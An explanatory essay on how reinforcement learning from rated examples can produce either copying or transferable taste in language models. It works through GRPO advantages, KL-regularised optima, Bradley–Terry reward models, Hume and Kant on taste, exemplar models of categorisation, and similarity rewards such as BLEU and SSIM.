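# Copying or taste: what reinforcement learning generalises from rated examples

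## How reinforcement learning uses rated examples

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure gives it a numerical score, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For language models, the method has succeeded most clearly where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code. Developers also use it for tasks with no single correct answer, where the only guide is a set of rated examples and it is much harder to tell what the model has learned.

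An editor who wants a language model to write more stories she loves might sort a few hundred existing stories into two piles, "love" and "okay". She probably can't write down what makes the loved stories good, so she relies on her ratings and hopes that what the model learns from them will generalise to new stories. Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) describes a similar case, in which one person sorted 178 paintings into the same two tiers and trained a model that paints by writing code.

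The model being trained is called the policy, and it is best thought of as a probability distribution over texts. Given the prompt "write a story about a lighthouse", it assigns some probability, mostly minuscule, to every possible text. Before reinforcement learning begins, the same model is called the base model. A rollout is one text sampled from the policy during training, and its reward is the number that text receives. In mathematics, the reward can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The editor has to build her reward from the two piles, for instance by training another model to predict her ratings, or by having a judge model compare each rollout with stories from the "love" pile.

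### One training step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to turn rewards into changes in the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward from a group of attempts as the estimate.

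A step begins with one prompt. The training program samples a group of rollouts from the current policy, often eight or sixteen (*DeepSeekMath* used 64), and scores each one. To calculate each rollout's advantage, it subtracts the group's mean reward from that rollout's reward. The original version also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around the mean. For example, if four lighthouse stories receive rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.25.

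| Story | Reward | Reward minus mean | After division by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.35 | −1.4 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| D | 0.9 | +0.35 | +1.4 |

The program now changes the policy's parameters so that C and D become more probable and A and B less so. Leaving aside a limit on the size of any single change, the update is

change in parameters ∝ (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

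Here x is the prompt, G is the number of rollouts, yᵢ is the i-th rollout and Aᵢ is its advantage. π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy gives to that rollout, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make it more probable. The advantage determines whether the update raises or lowers the rollout's probability, and how strongly. Every token (a word or a piece of one) in a story gets the same advantage, so a good opening sentence in story A becomes less probable along with the rest of the story.

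This calculation doesn't depend on how good the stories are in absolute terms. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the last two columns of the table unchanged, and if all four stories are bad, the policy still moves toward the least bad one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise notes that the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with others from the same prompt. So the reward only needs to get the order, and roughly the spacing, right among the policy's possible answers to one prompt, even if it isn't a true measure of literary merit.

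Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) drops this step because it gives extra weight to prompts on which all the rewards are nearly alike. When answers can be checked, those are the very easy and very hard questions, but when the reward is for taste, they may well be groups in which the judge had no real basis for telling the responses apart. If three stories score 0.70 and a fourth scores 0.74, the difference could easily be noise, yet dividing gives the fourth story an advantage of +1.7, more than story D earned above for being plainly the best. Dividing can also make advantages too small. Hugging Face's watercolour project switched it off because one rejected sketch raised the standard deviation and shrank every other advantage in its group.

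If all four lighthouse stories score 0.7, the mean is 0.7, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The same is true of any shared score, high or low. Bay and Yearick (2026) work this out exactly for rewards of 1 or 0 in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If k of G rollouts succeed, the length of GRPO's update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest when half succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that all succeed or all fail is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of eight, that is less than one in a hundred at p = 0.5 and about two in three at p = 0.05.

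Unanimous groups are common. From the recorded success rates of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Graded rewards tie less often, but *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a study that trained a model to rate image quality, still found identical rewards in 3,282 of 20,832 groups, or 15.75%. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards such groups and samples again. In *MR-IQA-2*, doing this removed the unanimous groups and improved the results somewhat, but it required nearly twice as many samples. The editor could get many unanimous groups if she sets her standard too high. If her reward is 1 for beating a loved story and 0 otherwise, and the base model almost never beats one, most groups are all zeros.

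### From comparisons to scores

The rewards in the example came from nowhere. The usual way of getting them from human judgement starts with comparisons, since people can often say which of two stories is better long before they could write the better one, as Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training from human feedback, points out. The standard model for turning comparisons into scores dates from 1952 and carries the names of Bradley and Terry:

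P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

P(a beats b) is the probability that the rater prefers output a to output b when both answer the same prompt, r(a) and r(b) are their scores, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when a scores 1 higher than b, and 88% when a scores 2 higher. The raters' choices are known but the scores are not, so the training program adjusts a reward model, which reads an output and returns r, to make the recorded choices as probable as it can.

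If an editor sorts stories into two piles, loved and okay, each loved story can be paired with each okay one and marked as the better of the two. A hundred stories in each pile give ten thousand pairs, all derived from two hundred decisions. The piles don't record how stories within them compare, so the reward model can't learn from these pairs that the editor adored one loved story and barely accepted another. Unless the stories answer the same prompts, the pairs also mix up quality with subject. If a loved story about a divorce is paired with an okay one about a dragon, the reward model may partly learn to give stories about dragons lower scores.

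The formula also assumes that people's choices reflect a single, stable score, which Lambert doubts. Preferences drift while people are labelling and depend on how the question is asked, and one score has to cover tone, length, format and taste together.

### What the reward makes optimal

Besides the single step, it helps to know where all the steps lead. When the reward comes from human preferences, developers usually maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for straying from the base model:

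maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(y)] is the average reward of the policy's outputs, π is the policy and π₀ the base model. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs that the policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy comes to favour things that the base model would rarely write. The number β, greater than zero, sets the price of straying. (The prompt belongs in every term, and the notation leaves it out to save space.)

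This problem has an exact solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives it by rewriting the whole objective as a divergence between the policy and one particular distribution. A divergence is smallest when its two sides coincide, so that distribution is the best policy:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all possible outputs makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the best policy is the base model reweighted by reward.

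Suppose the base model can write only three stories, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the optimal policy writes them with probabilities of 74%, 20% and 6%, so the best story is six times as likely as before but still rare. At β = 0.25, the best story's probability rises to 84%, and that of the lowest-reward story falls below 3%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a large β keeps the policy near the base model, while a β close to zero concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring outputs that the base model can produce.

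If the base model gives a story zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the reward. If the probability is tiny, a high reward increases it in the formula, but the story may never appear in a group of eight, and then training cannot reinforce it. A real training run may stop well short of the optimum that the formula describes.

Some developers leave the penalty out, as *DAPO* and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* do. The latter explains that the penalty keeps the policy among outputs on which a learned reward model is accurate, whereas the accuracy of a program that checks answers isn't limited to such outputs. That reason doesn't apply to the editor, because a reward fitted to two hundred stories is trustworthy, if at all, only for stories somewhat like those. The penalty also doesn't guarantee variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement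 Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pulls the policy toward a few outputs, so the penalty only counteracts that pull and needs careful tuning. Without the penalty, a policy that writes the single top-scoring story every time is optimal.

### Showing the examples or scoring against them

The editor has a simpler option, supervised fine-tuning, in which the training program feeds the loved stories to the model and raises the probability of each one, token by token. *DeepSeekMath* puts this method and GRPO into one formula. Fine-tuning takes its texts from the example set and weights them equally, whereas GRPO takes them from the policy itself and uses the reward to set how much each text counts and whether its probability goes up or down.

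Fine-tuning therefore raises the probability of everything in a loved story, including the narrator's name and the typing error on page two, because the method does not separate these from what the editor loved. It also does not use the "okay" pile. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) add in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that imitation is limited by the number and quality of the demonstrations, whereas trial and error can in principle go beyond them.

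In reinforcement learning the policy usually never receives the rated examples at all. They sit behind the reward, and all that reaches the policy is one number for each of its own attempts. This changes how copying could come about. A policy cannot pick up the narrator's name by reading it. It would have to produce the name by chance in some rollout, and the reward would have to be higher for it. That is a real barrier for long exact passages and hardly any barrier for habits such as short paragraphs or a melancholy ending, which a base model produces all the time. (The barrier disappears if the developer fine-tunes on the examples first or puts them into the prompt.)

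### From ratings to reward, from reward to policy

The editor's preference has to generalise twice before it reaches a new story, and it can fail to do so each time.

The reward has to capture the editor's taste from her ratings, but a few hundred ratings are compatible with many different rewards. If most of the stories she loved happen to be in the first person and most of the ones she rated okay are in the third, a reward for the word "I" separates the two groups nearly as well as a reward for whatever she responded to. Yu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in inferring an expert's goal from the expert's behaviour, where several different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The test is to have the editor rate new stories and see whether the reward ranks them as she does.

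The policy then has to learn this taste from the reward. Even a flawless reward only scores outputs for the prompts used in training, so a policy trained only on lighthouse prompts may write good lighthouse stories without improving at anything else. Hugging Face's *watercolour grpo judge led*, the description published with one of the watercolour models, reports that the model was trained on one subject, a peach hibiscus, and does not generalise to other drawing tasks. The test for this step is to give the policy new prompts and see whether its outputs still score well.

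A good result on one test does not imply a good result on the other, and the two steps also interact. As training proceeds, the policy's stories move away from those the editor rated and toward whatever scores highest, including stories the reward model overrates by mistake. A reward model can predict held-out ratings from the original piles very well and still be wrong about the stories the policy writes late in training, so the editor needs to rate those too. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" for this kind of reason.

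The hard choice is how closely the reward should follow the examples. If the reward is 1 for reproducing a story the editor loved word for word and 0 for anything else, the optimum shifts probability onto stories she already has. In practice the policy doesn't get that far, because no rollout ever matches and every group is all zeros. Partial credit for overlap makes the rewards differ within a group, but the policy then moves toward copying the story. If the reward is instead 1 for any readable story, every group is all ones and the optimum is the unchanged base model. A score for general quality does move the policy, but toward what most readers like, which the editor could have had without sorting any stories.

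## What separates copying from transferable taste

A policy can copy a loved story without repeating a sentence of it. Suppose that in one story from the editor's "love" pile a lighthouse keeper, Marta, finds a letter from her dead husband. Marta narrates, the paragraphs are short, and at the end she puts out the lamp. A new story could take more or less of this:

- the whole text, word for word;
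- nearly the whole text, with Marta renamed Anna and a few sentences reworded (a near-duplicate);
- the skeleton of the plot (a template), so that a shepherd finds a letter from his dead brother and finally lets the fire go out;
- the surface style, meaning the short paragraphs, the first-person narrator and the melancholy, in a story about something else;
- only the subject, so that there is a lighthouse in it.

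An editor who wants new stories has no use for word-for-word copies or near-duplicates, but stories can share a subject. By default, copying includes reusing a story's template but not its style. Reusing the sequence of events settles most of a writer's decisions, whereas reusing a stylistic choice such as short paragraphs still leaves the writer to come up with the content.

That default has exceptions in both directions. A sonnet follows a template, for example, but writing one isn't copying. A shared feature reflects taste if it helped make the old story good and does the same for the new one. The editor can check this by changing one feature at a time. If she rewrites Marta's story in the third person and likes it just as much, the first person wasn't why she loved it, and a policy that now writes everything in the first person is copying. If she likes it much less, the policy has picked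 up something she cares about, though it may still use the first person where it doesn't belong.

A pastiche passes this check when the prompt asks for one, because borrowing the style is part of the task. It becomes copying if the policy answers every prompt that way, or takes the author's plots as well as the style. A painter who spends twenty years on the same pond isn't copying either, as long as she keeps making new decisions about light and composition that work, but her pond pictures are no evidence that she could paint a horse. Similarly, the watercolour model that Hugging Face trained on a single hibiscus has at best shown that it can make good new decisions about that one subject.

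A harder case is a model that reliably picks the better of two stories on any subject but writes only melancholy monologues set by the sea. The word "taste" covers both judging stories and writing them, and this model seems to have only the first ability.

### Judging and producing

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define the two abilities formally for research ideas. They start from the impact of a paper p, which they take to be the citations it can expect over all future years:

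I(p) = Σₜ E[cₜ(p)]

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t after publication, and E is the expected value. In practice they stop the sum after a finite number of years. Judgement capability is then the probability that a model picks the paper with the higher impact from a pair, where both papers come from the same field and period:

JudgeCap(θ) = P(model θ picks the paper with the higher I)

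A coin toss scores 0.5. For ideation capability, a model φ reads a seed paper s and proposes a follow-up idea, and the measure is the average impact of those ideas over many seeds:

ThinkerCap(φ) = Eₛ[I(idea that φ proposes for s)]

On this definition, a model has strong scientific taste if it scores high on both JudgeCap and ThinkerCap. For the editor, I would be how much she would love a story. JudgeCap would measure how often the reward is higher for the story she would pick, and ThinkerCap how much she would love what the policy writes. JudgeCap depends on how well training turns her ratings into a reward, and ThinkerCap also depends on how well it turns that reward into a policy. Either score is evidence of taste rather than memory only if it is measured on pairs and prompts outside those she rated.

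The formula for ThinkerCap averages the values of individual ideas, so repeating ideas doesn't in itself lower the score. Variety needs a separate test, because the model with the seaside monologues could score very well if the monologues are good enough.

Hume and Kant disagreed about whether skill in judging works comes with skill in making them. David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), argued that people acquire both skills in the same way, through practice. Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), used "taste" only for judging and called the talent for producing "genius". He thought that some would-be works of art show taste without genius and others genius without taste. Reinforcement learning is closer to Kant's view, since a reward model can rank stories without being able to write one.

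### Hume's judges and Kant's followers

Hume thought that a feeling about a poem isn't true or false, yet some preferences look plainly worse than others. He resolved this by taking the "joint verdict" of good critics as the standard of taste. A good critic has sound sense, notices small differences, has practised, has compared many works and is free of prejudice, and few people meet all five conditions.

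For a developer, this makes the choice of raters as important as the number of ratings. It is also a reason to have raters compare works instead of scoring each one alone, because Hume thought that a person who has never compared works isn't qualified to judge any. It also explains how a reward can go wrong even with excellent raters. Hume says that the Italian poet Ariosto pleases readers by his clear expression and invention, despite his incoherent plots and constant interruptions. A reward fitted to the ratings of Ariosto's admirers could easily favour interruptions. The ratings alone wouldn't reveal the mistake. *Hume's Aesthetics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Hume's view that feelings are no reliable guide to what caused them.

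Hume acknowledges the objection that someone has to identify the good critics first. He reasonably replies that whether a person has good sense or is free of prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. In the story he borrows from *Don Quixote*, two men detect hints of leather and iron in a wine. Bystanders laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. Hume thinks that established principles of criticism can confirm a critic's judgment as the key confirmed theirs, but such principles are much easier to dispute than a key. He considered it absurd to rank Bunyan with Addison, and many readers now would put Bunyan first. A developer who picks raters by reputation may therefore select for the prejudices of a period along with its taste.

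Kant would object to collecting verdicts, because he thinks a judgement of taste has to come from the person's own response, which a hundred people praising a poem can't supply. But he also thinks taste needs examples more than any other faculty does, because no set of rules can replace them. How the learner uses them matters, since following an exemplary work means that "we draw from the same sources as our predecessor did", whereas imitating it means reproducing the product. He compares this with mathematics, where the ancient geometers still provide models of proof without making their readers mere imitators.

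At its worst, imitation becomes what Kant calls "aping", in which the pupil copies even the deformities that the master left in only because removing them would have weakened the idea. The editor can easily check for this. If the policy's stories reproduce the flaws of the stories the editor loved, such as a rushed middle or a favourite adverb, the policy has probably learned to resemble them. Kant calls the opposite failure "mannerism", in which a person tries only to be unlike everyone else, without the talent to make the result worth following. A reward for novelty alone would encourage mannerism, and Kant warns that originality can also produce "original nonsense".

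Kant's distinction suggests that a reward should score whether a new work succeeds, not how closely it resembles the old one. But he cannot explain how following works. He writes that the rule in a great work has no formula, that others must draw it from the work itself, and that how they do so "is hard to explain". He attributes it to a natural affinity between the minds of master and pupil. So the distinction helps to describe a result, but a developer can't use it to determine which training procedure leads to following.

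### Why ratings never settle on one rule

Kant's pupil has to find the source behind a few great works. Similarly, the editor's reward has to capture the source behind a few hundred ratings, but no finite set of ratings can identify that source uniquely. The table describes seven stories by four features, and the editor has rated the first six. An ending is "earned" if it follows from what the characters have done.

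| Story | Earned ending | First person | By the sea | Short | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | love |
| B | yes | yes | yes | no | love |
| C | yes | yes | no | yes | love |
| D | no | no | no | no | okay |
| E | no | no | no | yes | okay |
| F | no | yes | no | no | okay |
| G | yes | no | no | no | ? |

"She loves stories with an earned ending" fits all six ratings, and no other single feature does. By this rule she will love G.

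Psychologists who study how people learn categories contrast rules with exemplar models, in which the learner stores the examples and classifies a new item by its similarity to them. The best known is the generalised context model of Robert Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*. For two piles of equally familiar examples, it gives the probability that a learner puts item i in the "love" pile as

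P(love | i) = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ / (Σⱼ sᵢⱼ + Σₖ sᵢₖ), with sᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ)

The index j runs over the loved examples and k over the okay ones. The distance dᵢⱼ measures how different items i and j are. The similarity sᵢⱼ is 1 for identical items and falls quickly as the distance increases.

The distance between two stories is the number of features on which they differ. One difference gives a similarity of 0.368, two give 0.135 and three give 0.050. Story G differs from A on three features and from B and C on two, so its similarity to the loved stories adds up to 0.32. It differs from D on one feature and from E and F on two, which adds up to 0.64. The exemplar model therefore gives only a 33% probability that she loves G. Yet it assigns each of the six rated stories to the correct pile with a probability of at least 82%. Its predictions match the rule's on all the stories the editor has rated, but not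 on G.

Two rules, or two exemplar models, can also disagree about G. The rule "She loves any story with at least two of first person, sea and shortness" fits all six ratings too, but it ignores the ending and puts G in the "okay" pile. An exemplar model can also accept G. Fuller versions of the model weight each feature to represent attention. If a different ending adds 2.8 to the distance and any other difference adds 0.4, the probability for G rises to 89%. Four yes-or-no features allow sixteen possible stories, and six ratings leave ten of them unrated, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to complete the editor's taste that are consistent with her ratings. More ratings would reduce that number, but real stories have far more than four features.

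Which candidate a learner settles on depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow both. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed a way to measure this bias. Suppose that green objects are "daxes", purple ones are "feps", and shape is irrelevant. One learner sees only diamonds in the two colours and then has to name a green circle. Another also sees a purple circle labelled "fep" before taking the same test. A learner that has found the colour rule says "dax" in both conditions. An exemplar learner is less sure if it has seen the purple circle, because that circle has the same shape as the test object. The drop in accuracy between the two conditions measures how much the learner relies on overall resemblance.

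The editor could run the same experiment on her reward model. She would train it once without any seaside stories and once with a few mediocre ones added, and use it each time to score a good seaside story. If the second score is much lower, the model has learned to penalise the seaside setting itself.

A learner that relies on examples can still do more than copy them. Nosofsky reanalysed an experiment in which people learned to sort descriptions of club members, who varied in age, education and marital status, into two clubs. Training left out the most typical member of each club, yet people classified those two more confidently than any description they had seen. The exemplar model predicts this without storing any rule or average. It gives the unseen typical members an 86.5% chance of being put in the right club, against 78% for the descriptions people had seen most often. The typical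 members are less similar to the stored examples overall, but far more similar to their own club than to the other one. By the same logic, a reward that compares a story with both the loved and the okay pile can be highest for a story unlike any in either, whereas a reward for closeness to loved stories alone favours stories that resemble them.

Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a learner which applies one rule everywhere can over-generalise when the data contain many rare cases with their own patterns. For example, an editor who usually wants an earned ending may love one story because it simply stops.

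### Tests for copying and taste

Many rules fit the ratings, so only cases outside the rated examples can show which rule a model has learned. One way to start is to plot each output's distance from the nearest rated example against a quality score from someone not involved in the training. Quality drops with distance if the policy is copying, but stays high farther from the examples if it has taste. The plot should also include the base model's outputs, because a capable base model may already write good stories unlike the editor's.

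The result depends heavily on how one measures distance. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) measures originality (o) as the share of an output's longer n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that do not occur in the model's training data. It combines this with a quality score (q) by taking their harmonic mean, 2oq/(o + q). An output with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5, so an original output of very poor quality can't score well. The editor would instead count n-grams missing from her rated stories. She would do better to keep originality and quality separate, since she wants to see where quality starts to fall.

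N-gram overlap catches verbatim copies and most near-duplicates, but it misses the story about the shepherd and his brother's letter, which may share no run of five words with Marta's story. A measure based on meaning could catch the shepherd story, but it may also count every new lighthouse story as a near-copy. No single distance threshold separates faulty copying from harmless copying, so a reader who knows the loved stories well should look at the best-scoring outputs.

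Holding out subjects is simpler. The editor keeps all stories about sport, for example, out of both the ratings and the training prompts, then tests the reward and the policy on sport. This exposes a reward that favours particular subjects, such as lighthouses, but not a template that works with any subject, such as a plot about a found letter.

New raters can reveal whether a reward reflects one person's quirks, but raters can disagree even when nothing has gone wrong. Hume allowed for blameless differences in taste, and suggested that a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. If the aim was to learn one editor's taste, her own fresh ratings are a better test than a stranger's. Agreement can also mislead, because a held-out rater with the same schooling as the original rater may overvalue melancholy in the same way and so fail to expose the mistake.

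The most direct test of judging uses works that are good in an unfamiliar way, like story G if the editor turns out to love it. She collects stories she loves that lack the usual features of her "love" pile, and pairs them with mediocre stories that have those features. A reward that has learned only the features will repeatedly score the mediocre story higher. The set also needs stories that are strange and bad, because otherwise a reward that gives high scores to anything strange would pass. Good unfamiliar stories are hard to find in any number, and the editor can only collect kinds of unfamiliarity she already recognises. The test also doesn't measure whether the policy could write such a story.

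To measure variety, the developer samples many outputs and counts how many are really different. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) describes NoveltyBench, which has a model answer each prompt ten times. A second model groups the answers it treats as equivalent, and the number of groups is the novelty score, which the benchmark reports alongside a quality score. This would catch a policy that gives every lighthouse the same keeper. But a policy that answered every prompt with the same ten plots would get the top novelty score, so the editor should also compare outputs across prompts. A policy that recited ten different stories from the "love" pile word for word would also get the top novelty score, along with an excellent quality score. The painter with her pond might get a low novelty score without having copied anything.

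## Rewards for closeness to a reference answer

The most direct way to turn a rated example into a reward is to use it as a reference and score each rollout by its similarity to that reference. If the editor makes Marta's story the reference for the prompt "write a story about a lighthouse", an exact copy of her story gets the highest possible reward. Whether the policy ends up copying it depends on how similarity is measured, how strongly training pushes toward the maximum reward, and how many different references there are.

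### Measures of similarity

The simplest measures count shared words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, looks at the output's n-grams, usually runs of one to four words, and asks what share of them also occur in the reference:

BLEU = BP · exp(Σₙ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share for runs of n words (n-grams), and the weights wₙ are usually equal and add up to 1. Each n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating one matching phrase doesn't raise the score. BP, a penalty for short outputs, is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference's length and c is the output's.

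Suppose the reference is "the keeper put out the lamp" and the output is "the keeper lit the lamp". Four of the output's five words match, and so do two of its four word pairs. The output means the opposite of the reference, but its BLEU score, computed on single words and word pairs, is 0.82 · √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.52. The factor of 0.82 is the penalty for being shorter than the reference. "She extinguished the light" means nearly the same as the reference but scores 0, because it shares no word pairs with it.

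ROUGE, the usual measure in summarisation, divides by the reference's n-grams instead:

ROUGE-n = (n-grams shared with the reference) / (n-grams in the reference)

This form of ROUGE does not penalise extra text, so any output that contains the whole reference gets the highest possible score.

Embedding similarity compares meanings instead of words. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding e, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

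similarity = e(y) · e(y*) / (‖e(y)‖ ‖e(y*)‖)

The output is y and the reference is y*. "She extinguished the light" now scores well. The reference still gets the maximum reward of 1, but the policy can earn almost as much with a close paraphrase.

For images, a common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in two images u and v:

SSIM(u, v) = (2μᵤμᵥ + c₁)(2σᵤᵥ + c₂) / ((μᵤ² + μᵥ² + c₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂))

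The means μ measure brightness, the variances σ² measure contrast, and the covariance σᵤᵥ measures how closely the light and dark areas of the two images line up. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Only identical images score 1. In a line drawing, moving a thin line by a few pixels can remove most of the covariance, though a viewer would barely notice.

### When copying is optimal

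A copy gets the top reward under all these measures, but copying is not necessarily the best policy. When training penalises departures from the base model, the optimal policy weights each output's base probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A copy with a low base probability may therefore remain unlikely despite its high reward.

Suppose the base model writes a copy of the reference with probability 10⁻⁶ and good original work with probability 10⁻². The copy's reward is 1, and the original work, which resembles the reference in some ways, gets 0.6. Under the optimal policy,

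P(copy) / P(original) = (10⁻⁶ / 10⁻²) · exp((1 − 0.6)/β) = 10⁻⁴ · exp(0.4/β)

The copy and original work are equally likely when β = 0.4/ln(10⁴), or about 0.043. Original work is about 3.4 times as likely as the copy at β = 0.05, but the copy is more than 48,000 times as likely at β = 0.02. If a developer lowered β from 0.05 to 0.02 to speed up learning, the model's output would change from mostly original work to almost only copies.

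Copying wins when β is below the difference in reward divided by the logarithm of the ratio of base probabilities. This threshold is proportional to the difference in reward, so it would fall from 0.043 to 0.011 if original work scored 0.9 instead of 0.6. The copy's rarity matters less because it enters through a logarithm, and a copy a million times rarer still wins when β is below 0.017. Rarity protects much against copying only when it is extreme. A base model might have a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ of writing a whole story word for word, which would lower the threshold to about 0.0003.

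Templates don't have that protection. Suppose the example has a third output, a story that reuses the reference's plot with new characters, with a base probability of 10⁻³ and a reward of 0.8. It becomes likelier than original work once β drops below 0.087, while the full copy does so only below 0.029. At β = 0.05, where original work is still far likelier than the copy, the template story is 5.5 times likelier than original work.

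Without the penalty, copying is optimal however rare the copy was at the start.

### How partial credit leads to the copy

If a copy has a probability of 10⁻⁶, about one in 125,000 groups of eight will contain one, so a reward for exact matches alone would almost never change the policy.

With partial credit, the policy can learn to copy the reference without ever being given it. Suppose the reference has ten features, such as the narrator's name, the letter and the lamp at the end. The base model includes each with probability 0.25, independently of the others, so all ten occur together about once in a million rollouts. The reward is the share of the features that a rollout contains. An average rollout has two or three, and the best of eight usually has four or five. The update makes that rollout and its features more probable. Once each feature has a probability of 0.5, all ten occur together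 about once in a thousand rollouts, and at 0.8 about once in nine.

Each feature in the example is worth a tenth of the reward, so the narrator's name counts as much as the earned ending. The policy first learns the features it can most easily produce, which may not be the ones that made the reference good.

A student project at Stanford University tried something close to this with drawings. The students started with a version of SketchRNN that could already draw owls. SketchRNN draws one pen stroke at a time. They rewarded it for similarity to one fixed owl drawing, measured by SSIM. In other runs, for comparison, the reward came from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a caption. It was the probability that CLIP gave to "a sketch of an owl" over similar captions for a cat, dog, bird and fish. In one version CLIP scored only the finished drawing, and in another it scored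 the drawing after every 25 strokes. Each run lasted 5,000 drawings, and the students then evaluated 2,000 sketches from each model.

| Reward | CLIP score | Sketches that a separate classifier took for owls | Coverage of human owl drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.478 | 97.7% | 0.254 |
| SSIM to one owl | 0.284 | 86.0% | 0.187 |
| CLIP, finished drawing | 0.585 | 99.1% | 0.156 |
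| CLIP, every 25 strokes | 0.644 | 96.4% | 0.244 |

The SSIM model learned the target's tilted head and body outline, but its sketches lacked features that make an owl recognisable, such as eyes and feathers. It had moved closer to the reference and become worse at drawing owls. The CLIP column is an unfair test because two of the models were trained on that score. On the separate classifier, only the model that CLIP scored on finished drawings beat the starting model, and it lost the most variety. The numbers are also fragile. In a second table, with 500 sketches per model, the students list the every-25-strokes reward under the same nominal setting with a CLIP score of 0.389 and a classifier rate of 76.8%, below the SSIM model's rate. The loss of eyes and feathers is more informative than the exact ranking.

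### Many prompts with one reference each

Copying pays much less when every prompt has its own reference. If training covers thousands of prompts and shows each one only once or twice, the policy has little chance to learn the references one by one. For the next prompt, all it can do is write something that is likely to be close to a reference it has never met. In effect it maximises

E[s(y, y*)]

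where s is the similarity measure and the average runs over all the references y* that a good writer might have supplied for that prompt. A policy can raise this average only by learning what good answers have in common, which is general knowledge of a kind.

But the editor may not want what good answers have in common. Suppose good writers would answer the lighthouse prompt with five kinds of story, such as ghost stories and comedies, equally often. A story of one kind has a similarity of 1 to references of that kind and 0.2 to the rest, so its expected reward is (1 + 4 × 0.2)/5 = 0.36. A bland blend with a similarity of 0.5 to all five has a higher expected reward, 0.5, even if no reader would pick it. This averaging does little harm on factual questions, because good answers to them agree on most of what matters.

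In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models with BLEU as the reward on thousands of prompts. They first checked whether BLEU agrees with people, using about 900 pairs of chatbot answers for which a user had picked the better one. BLEU with five references, all from strong language models, picked the same answer as the user 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. Agreement depended on the quality of the references. It was more than 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 60.9% with one from a model with half a billion parameters, which is worse than choosing by length.

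For training they gathered 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, with one reference each. They kept the 5,000 on which the base model's BLEU was lowest and ran GRPO over them once, with eight rollouts per prompt. A language model then judged the results on four benchmarks of instruction following. For the base model Qwen2.5-7B, they report:

| Training | Average of four benchmarks | Creative tasks |
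|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 51.3 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the references, one pass | 40.0 | 60.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the references, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | – |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 66.7 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 67.2 |

The benchmarks use different prompts from training, so reciting the training references wouldn't have helped, and random rewards produced almost no improvement. The policy must therefore have learned something general from BLEU, which only counts matching words. Two annotators, both co-authors of the paper, also compared 120 pairs of outputs. One rated the BLEU-trained model's output at least as good as that of the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%.

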